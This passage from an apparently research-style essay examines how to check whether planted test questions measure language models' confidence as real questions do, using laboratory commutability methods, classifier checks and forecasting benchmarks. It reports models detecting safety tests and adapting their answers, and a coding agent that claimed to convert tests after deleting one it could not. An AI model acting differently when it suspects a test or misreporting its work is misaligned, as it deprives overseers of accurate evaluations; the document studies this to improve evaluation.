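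peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they involve a single added line in a single environment. The line might also work as a hint that good behaviour matters here, which is not quite the same as making the model believe in a test. And if the model already suspected one in some of the runs without the line, the comparison understates the effect of suspicion.

None of this shows that confidence would change too. Models in *The Confidence Game* became more overconfident when they earned a fee for winning a task, so confidence reports can respond to circumstances. But a fee is an explicit incentive, and a suspected test might raise or lower reported confidence. A model could hedge more to avoid a possible penalty for overconfidence, or hedge less to gain possible marks for definite answers.

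An evaluator could measure this with a design that researchers have used to check drug-testing laboratories. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent 50 volunteer laboratories urine samples, some drug-free and some with added drugs, both openly and blind. The evaluator would ask a language model the same questions with a line announcing a test, with a line of similar length announcing that a customer will use the answer, and with neither line.

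The evaluator would have to record accuracy as well as confidence, because a model that expects a test may also work harder. Suppose that when it expects a customer, it states 85% confidence on average and is right 75% of the time. When it expects a test, it states 80% and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence differs by only 5 points, but it is overconfident by 10 points with customers, and the test would not show this.

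### Questions from real use

The obvious remedy is to study what models do for real users instead of planting difficulties. Zhang (2026) did this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, using 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Some sessions came from a public dataset and others from the work of Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. A language model judged whether the agent had oversold its success, a category that includes overstating certainty. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

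Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the 4,788 public sessions that the judge scored for it, and in 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. Since these were people's actual projects, suspicion of a test is unlikely to explain the result. But the public rate was nearly 20 times the Transluce rate, so how common the problem appears in real use depends on which sessions are examined. An evaluator who had only the Transluce sessions would have concluded that severe overselling hardly ever happens.

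The method also depends on a record that contradicts the agent's claim. Here the session showed the deleted test. If a model reports to a mathematician that it is 70% confident in a conjecture, nothing in the conversation shows whether that is too high. Even when the answers are known, miscalibration can be detected only across many comparable reports. Severe overselling is a much cruder failure than miscalibration, though probably more harmful.

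Developers can also try to make their tests more like real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside ordinary tests and monitoring. A news summary of that document, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), advises software builders to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. Houston did something similar when it studied how evidence arrives before inventing any cases.

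### Mixing planted questions into ordinary work

Houston's approach keeps the known answers that real questions lack, by hiding a few planted cases among many real ones. A little probability shows when this works. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that are planted, and suppose some feature is $\lambda$ times as common in planted questions as in real ones. Then the chance that a question with this feature is planted is

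$$\frac{\pi\lambda}{\pi\lambda + 1 - \pi}$$

Planting only a small share of questions makes tests harder to recognise from weak cues, but helps little when the cues are strong. Suppose a slightly stilted phrase is ten times as common in planted questions as in ordinary ones. If half of all questions are planted, a question with this phrase is planted 91% of the time. If only 1% are planted, the figure falls to 9%, and someone who treated every such question as a test would usually be wrong. But if the phrase is a thousand times as common in planted questions, the figure is 91% even when only 1% are planted.

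Mixing planted questions with genuine ones may also help less with models than with people. A forensic analyst works through many cases and learns roughly how often one is a test. A language model usually handles each conversation separately, so it can't learn the rate this way. Its expectations come mostly from training, so planting one question in a hundred instead of one in two may not change how likely it is to treat any one of them as a test. Mixing should work better inside a long session, where the model has a good deal of genuine work in its context before the planted question. Each planted question then needs to fit its surroundings, so it takes more work to write.

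Low rates also require many real questions. To get 500 planted answers at a rate of 1%, the evaluator needs 49,500 real questions. A company with a popular product already has these, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

### Whether a classifier can tell planted from real

Before relying on a disguise, an evaluator can check it by training a classifier to separate planted questions from real ones. If a simple classifier can tell them apart, a large language model probably can too. Kamiński and colleagues separated answerable from unanswerable questions using word counts alone.

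If the planted questions all lack a fact and the users' questions are all complete, the classifier may succeed by detecting the missing fact, which a good model should also detect. Planted questions with missing facts should therefore be compared with users' questions that also lack something, and complete questions with complete ones. Edited versions of the same question should all go in the training data or all in the test data. Otherwise the classifier can score below chance, as the word-count classifier did on SUM.

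The classifier should also receive everything the model receives, including the instructions, the answer format and any tool responses. Even a natural question does not hide the test if it comes with a request for a confidence score that no user would make.

An AUROC near 0.5 is only partly reassuring. With 50 planted and 50 real test questions, chance alone moves the AUROC by about 0.11 in either direction at the usual 95% level, so the evaluator could conclude very little from a result of 0.58. With 200 of each, the margin is still almost 0.06.

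The average can also hide a few obvious fakes. Suppose 5% of the planted questions are unmistakable and the rest are indistinguishable from real ones. The AUROC is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, which looks like a pass. The evaluator should therefore read the questions the classifier classified with the highest confidence. A weak classifier may miss cues that a stronger model would detect, so the check should include a language model at least as capable as the one under test.

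The classifier is useful after the test as well. The evaluator can rank the planted questions by how artificial the classifier finds them and see whether the model's confidence falls equally on all of them. If it falls by 40 points on the most artificial third and by 5 on the most natural third, the model is probably responding to cues, and the 5 is a better guide to what users will get. (The artificial ones might simply have larger gaps in them, so the two groups need to be equally hard to answer.)

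Even if no classifier can tell a planted set from natural questions, the set can mislead evaluators, because a model may still respond differently to questions that look alike. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for instance, Gemma 3 caught far more planted multiplication errors than natural ones that looked much the same. To find such a difference, the evaluator has to compare the model's responses to planted and natural items, as in a commutability check.

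## How to check that planted difficulty stands in for real difficulty

Chemists and AI researchers have planted difficulty in many ways, and it has not always behaved like real difficulty. The table lists cases from both fields. In each row, the native sample is the real case that the planted version was meant to stand in for.

| Case | What the evaluator planted | What the evaluator therefore knew | Native sample | Did the planted kind behave like the real kind? |
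|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D assays | Vitamin added to serum | The true rise in concentration | Serum with vitamin from the donor's own body | Not for the DiaSorin assay, loosely for two newer ones |
| Clopidogrel assays | Drug added to plasma | The true concentration | Plasma from people who had taken the drug | No, it lacked a metabolite that turns back into the drug |
| Protein searches | Sequences absent from the sample | That every match to them is wrong | Wrong matches to real sequences | Mostly in ordinary searches, not in two-step ones |
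| Altered questions | A missing fact or a false premise | Sometimes the exact chance of being right, often only the direction | Unanswerable questions that people really asked | Only partly, since the wording contains different cues |
| Damaged models | Errors on easy questions | Which answers were right | The intact model's errors on hard questions | Average confidence became more realistic, ranking did not improve |
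| Steered activations | Higher or lower internal confidence | The direction only | Ordinary differences between questions | Similar activations at modest strengths, other behaviour mostly untested |
| Low scores in reasoning | Written doubt about a step | Whether the step was wrong | The model's own doubt at its own errors | No, models acted on planted doubt but had almost none of their own |
| Errors in reasoning | A wrong step | Where the error was | The model's own wrong steps | No, models usually caught far more of the planted ones |

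In the laboratory cases, the evaluator planted something and so knew either the true value or that a result was an error. With language models, the evaluator sometimes knows only which way confidence should move, and checking the direction is a much weaker test. In the blackboard puzzle with four possible answers, confidence in any one of them should fall to 25%. A model whose confidence fell from 95% to 90% would pass a test of direction while still being 65 points too confident.

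In two of the worst failures, with clopidogrel and with multiplication errors, the planted items were almost perfect copies of real ones but appeared in different surroundings. An evaluator therefore has to compare the responses to planted and real items as well as the items themselves.

For confidence, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* comes closest to doing this. Its probes improved in calibration but not in ranking, so an evaluator should check the two separately.

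### A commutability check for confidence reports

The check compares two gaps, much as the difference-in-bias method compares two biases. For any set of questions, let the gap $G$ be mean stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. The evaluator measures it on natural questions and on planted ones, and subtracts:

$$D = G_{\text{natural}} - G_{\text{planted}}$$

The confidence report takes the place of the routine method here, and the answer key takes the place of the reference method. If $D$ is near zero, the planted set estimates the model's overconfidence on natural questions about correctly. The model may still be poorly calibrated. If it is 20 points overconfident on both sets, $D$ is zero, and the planted set is a good stand-in because it reveals that overconfidence.

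The steps are:

1. Choose one model, one prompt and one way of asking for confidence.
2. Decide how large a difference would matter, and write this tolerance $C$ down before collecting any answers.
3. Collect natural questions with known answers, and match the planted ones to them for difficulty.
4. Put both kinds to the model in the same format.
5. Calculate $D$ with a 95% interval, and see whether the interval lies inside $\pm C$, outside it or across one of its limits.

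Suppose an evaluator has set a tolerance of 0.05 and gets these results:

| | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 400 |
| Mean confidence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gap | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The difference is 0.11. Its standard error, counting only the sampling error in accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{2000} + \frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{400}} \approx 0.025$$

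so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.16. All of it lies beyond the tolerance, and the planted set is noncommutable for this model and this way of asking. Someone who had seen only the planted questions would have called the model 4 points overconfident, while its users got one that was 15 points overconfident.

(A more careful evaluator would subtract the outcome from the stated confidence on each question and use the spread of those differences, which also takes in the variation in confidence. Related questions need grouping, too. Of the nine conjectures that the model solved for Khaitan and colleagues, two fell to one argument and three to another, so the nine successes amount to about six independent ones.)

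The 400 natural questions were enough to reject the planted set, but a sample that small was unlikely to show that the set was acceptable. The interval extends 0.049 on either side of $D$, so it fits inside a tolerance of 0.05 only if $D$ is within about 0.001 of zero. Even a perfect stand-in would pass only about 4% of the time. To give a perfect stand-in an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need roughly 1,500 natural questions. Planting more questions wouldn't help much, since even with an unlimited number the evaluator would still need about 870 natural ones.

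Laboratories work out in advance how many samples they need. For *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials*, researchers first measured 27 patient samples and used the scatter in the results to simulate studies of different sizes. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2* recommends a margin of less than half the tolerance, which here would take about 3,300 natural questions. It also warns that failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it, so an evaluator who finds "no significant difference" with 50 natural questions has almost no evidence that planted difficulty matches real difficulty.

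Vierbaum and colleagues call the choice of tolerance decisive and report that laboratories have no agreed way of making it. For confidence reports, the tolerance should probably depend on how users act on the reported confidence. If a hospital accepts a model's answers without review whenever the model's confidence is at least 90%, it could ask how far below 90% the share of correct answers could fall before it would want to resume review. Evaluators should choose the tolerance before they see the measured difference, because someone who has already seen a difference of 0.11 can find a reason to tolerate 0.17.

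The average can also hide opposite errors. If the planted set understates overconfidence by 15 points on medical questions and overstates it by 15 on legal ones, an even mixture gives a $D$ of zero. The IFCC paper calls an average bias meaningless when the patient samples come from two different populations, and recommends assessing each population separately. For the same reason, $D$ needs to be assessed separately for each kind of question, and for each band of confidence within that kind.

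### Matching the two sets for difficulty

In the example, the model was right on 72% of the planted questions and 71% of the natural ones. If it had been right on only 50% of the natural ones, the larger gap on those questions might have come from difficulty alone. As difficulty changes, models' confidence usually changes less than their accuracy, so they are too confident on hard questions and often not confident enough on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

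Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies a question's difficulty without changing anything else about it. The model is told a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It then guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. A wider margin makes the question easier.

| Margin | Mean stated confidence | Real probability | Gap |
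|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

If an evaluator treated the 20-year questions as planted and the 1-year questions as natural, $D$ would be 36 points. The planted set would clearly fail the check, even though the questions in both sets are about the same thing and the same people.

Michael and colleagues explain the effect as regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves only part of the way when accuracy moves. Suppose that mean confidence is $k + s\,a$, where $a$ is accuracy and $s$ is below 1. The gap is then

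$$G = k - (1-s)\,a$$

which grows as the questions get harder. A line through the two rows of the table has $s$ of about 0.56, so the models' confidence rose by a little over half a point for each point of accuracy.

The size of the effect differs a great deal between models. In the six that did not reason at length, overconfidence rose by 0.73 points on average for each point of difficulty. In the five reasoning models it rose by 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 was at 0.996, which means that its confidence barely responded to difficulty at all. If the same relationship held elsewhere, a planted set that was 20 points easier than the natural one would create a false difference of about 15 points for the first group and 3 for the second. Matching might therefore matter less for newer reasoning models, but an evaluator can't assume so for a model that nobody has tested this way. (All eleven date from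 2025 or earlier.)

Chemists take the same precaution when they compare biases at the concentration of the test material. In one analysis of the vitamin D materials, Wise and colleagues left out 12 of the 50 donors because their vitamin D levels were higher than those of any material tested, to see whether this changed the conclusion.

To match planted and natural questions by difficulty, the evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answers being tested. The model can attempt every question several times, and the evaluator can sort the questions by how often it got them right, then use new attempts for the check. Choosing natural questions because the model has just got them wrong would exaggerate its overconfidence.

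A model's own ratings are a poor measure of how difficult questions are. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a planted red herring. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success rates. The red herring also hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy. Planting can therefore add much more difficulty to some questions than to others, so the evaluator has to match questions by their difficulty after planting.

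Sometimes none of the planted questions match the real ones in difficulty. The model in Khaitan and colleagues' study solved 10% of its conjectures, so a planted set on which it scores 70% is of little use for comparison. The evaluator would have to plant much harder questions before running the check.

### Ignorance planted by instruction

One study comes close to carrying out the whole check. Researchers who test models as forecasters often run out of recent events, so some ask about older events and instruct the model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this planted ignorance with real ignorance in nine models, using 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had outcomes that were probably in every model's training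 data, and the rest had outcomes too recent to be in any model's training data.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose outcomes they could have seen than on the others. If planted ignorance worked like real ignorance, the instruction should have removed all of that advantage, but it removed only 48%. It removed 91% on business questions and 33% on political ones, perhaps because training data repeat election results so often.

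Li and colleagues tested whether the newer questions were simply harder by giving the same questions to two models. Events from the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored better on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although it scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions about events after both models' training data ended. This is only one pair of models, but the comparison is a good way to hold difficulty fixed.

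The planted version made the models look better than they were, and their written reasoning didn't reveal this. Under the strictest prompt, at least 98% of the reasoning in both types of model contained no reference to later events. The reasoning models made fewer such references but still kept more of the advantage.

### Repeating the check, and checking the check

The result of this check applies only to the model and the way of asking for confidence that were tested. Linsinger and colleagues stress that, for blood samples, commutability holds for particular pairs of methods, and a different way of asking for confidence is in effect a different method. Qwen3-4B was falsely certain far more often when it gave its confidence as a score than when it gave it in words, so a planted set could easily stand in well for real difficulty in one format but not the other.

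Averaging results across different prompts can hide a reversal in which model does better. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) report that on a set of grade-school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points. Across four benchmarks, they found 16 reversals among 270 comparisons, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

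Li and Ni propose a rule that the researcher applies before seeing any data. If the researcher will name a setting when publishing the result, as in "accuracy with two examples", each version of that setting gets its own result. Otherwise, as with the exact wording of the instructions, the researcher averages over several versions. For confidence reports, the researcher would check percentages and verbal answers separately but average over small changes of wording. When in doubt, Li and Ni keep the results separate, since separating two settings that agree loses only some statistical power.

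A test can also fail because the planted change never reaches the model. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) edited questions from five safety benchmarks to see whether two small models' scores changed when they should. One edit changed how the answer options were labelled, but on two of the benchmarks it never reached the model because the scoring program built its own prompt from other fields. The scores stayed exactly the same, which looked like a good result. An evaluator who plants a warning that shouldn't affect confidence could make the same mistake, because a warning that never reaches the model gives the same result as a good model that ignores it.

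Another of their programs could read only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest as wrong. In a confidence test, that would look like severe overconfidence. While repairing the pipeline, Li and colleagues also introduced a new fault that set some differences to exactly zero. The practical lesson is to save the exact text that the model received, confirm that the planted change is in it, and count the replies that the program couldn't read. (None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of their proposed safeguards, but two of the safeguards did not exist yet, so none could have.)

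Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sees such problems as signs of a general gap. He writes that AI evaluation "rarely engages with modern measurement theory", and he calls for a theory that combines the laboratory science of measurement with the methods psychologists use for traits they can't observe directly. His proposal is an outline and gives no procedure for assessing confidence, but it distinguishes things one can read off an instrument from things one has to infer. The gap between confidence and accuracy on 400 questions can be measured almost directly, whereas honesty about real unknowns has to be inferred, and inferring it from a planted test requires a chain of assumptions.

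### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose half of all models are sound reporters, meaning that their confidence is reliable on real unknowns. Sound reporters pass a certain planted test 95% of the time. Unsound ones pass 60% of the time, because a model can also pass by spotting cues, by habitual caution or by luck. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 61\%$$

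$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 11\%$$

A pass raises the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 61%, and a fail lowers it from 50% to 11%. It would take between four and five independent passes to cancel out one fail, but real passes are seldom independent. Five puzzle sets by the same writer may share a cue, and a model that has learned the cue will pass all five.

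This asymmetry arises when unsound reporters often pass the test. If only 10% of them passed, a single pass would raise the probability that the reporter is sound to 90%. Evaluators can therefore make a pass more informative by removing easy ways to pass, for example by pairing deletions with harmless warnings or by disguising the test.

The figures also depend on sound reporters rarely failing, which may not hold if the test is noncommutable. The DiaSorin assay measured patients' vitamin D correctly but failed to recover added vitamin D. Suppose a confidence test has a one-in-four chance of this defect, and a defective test fails 80% of sound reporters. Sound reporters then fail about 24% of the time overall (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 80%). If unsound reporters still fail 40% of the time, a fail lowers the probability of soundness only to 37%, and a pass raises it only to 56%.

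Before rejecting a model, the evaluator should ask whether a model that reports its confidence soundly could also have failed. For instance, Gemini's high confidence on damaged olympiad puzzles may have been justified if it had already learned the answers in training. A commutability check helps because it shows directly how far the planted set misrepresents the natural gap, at least for questions with answers.

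### Forecasts as natural questions

The check needs natural questions whose answers nobody knew when the model replied. Forecasting questions are the most convenient source. Nobody planted their difficulty, their answers can't have been in the training data, and the outcomes eventually become known.

For forecasting questions, the evaluator needs to record the model's confidence in whichever outcome it favoured. A forecaster usually states the probability that an event will happen, and averaging those probabilities does not measure overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 90% to half of its events and 10% to the rest, and these happen 70% and 30% of the time. Its average probability is 50% and half of the events happen, so the gap between confidence and accuracy appears to be zero. Measured by the outcomes it favoured, the model is 90% confident and 70% correct.

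To avoid waiting for outcomes, which is slow, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as of a recent past date, 1 July 2026. The training data of all their models ended before then. One question was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. AI agents could research each question, but only in an archive of earlier material and in web pages that a separate model had screened for later information.

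The best agents were well calibrated. GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 0.058, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score roughly 0.05 or 0.06 by chance on a set this small, because each of the ten bins holds only about 29 questions on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra but had a calibration error of 0.110, so accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration.

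On 54 questions that also appeared on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, the leading agents did about as well as the market price. But the best agent's squared error was only 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. On about a quarter of all the questions, the agents did worse on average than that constant forecast, whether or not they did research. Wang and colleagues traced some of these failures to a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. They also acknowledge that some questions were written when the outcomes were already known, which could have influenced the selection.

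In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding and Guo (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches before kick-off. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. All four picked the same result in 92% of matches, so using several models would have added little independent evidence.

An evaluator also has to decide which forecasts count as typical. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without letting them do research. Four Claude models from 2025 and early 2026 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on the questions that postdated their training (lower is better). Giving the overall share of events that happened as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216. The topic made more difference than the choice among these models. Claude Opus 4.1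 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and 0.208. Some of this is noise, because only 34 questions were on geopolitics. Still, a planted set could match real difficulty well on one topic and poorly on another, and an evaluator who pooled the topics might miss this.

### Questions that never resolve

Unlike many real unknowns, forecasts come with a date when the answer should be known. Open conjectures, disputed events with no surviving records, and questions about what would have happened otherwise may never be answered.

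Khaitan and colleagues' study does not get round this, although it scored a model on open mathematics within weeks. The model had stated how likely it was to solve each problem, and that outcome was known once the attempt ended. Other people have since resolved three conjectures that the model did not, and 75 are still open, so the study does not show how well the model would judge whether the conjectures are true.

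Waiting longer would help, and language models now solve open problems often enough that answers should arrive faster. But the problems that get solved first are probably easier than the rest. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in its verdict on each of 100 conjectures. Within five years, mathematicians settle 40 of them, and the model turns out to be right on 32, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If it is right on only 30 of the other 60, its true accuracy is 62%, but nobody will know while those 60 remain open. The hard-easy effect makes this kind of error likely.

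The kind of doubt may also differ, since chance partly decides a football match but not whether a conjecture is true. A model could have learned from thousands of past matches how often favourites win, but that would teach it little about when a plausible proof idea fails.

An evaluator can get some evidence by recording a model's confidence on many open questions now, then measuring its overconfidence each year on the questions that settled that year. If overconfidence is 2 points in the first year, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, it is probably even higher on the questions that remain open. A steady level would be more reassuring, but assuming the same level for questions that never settle would still be an extrapolation.
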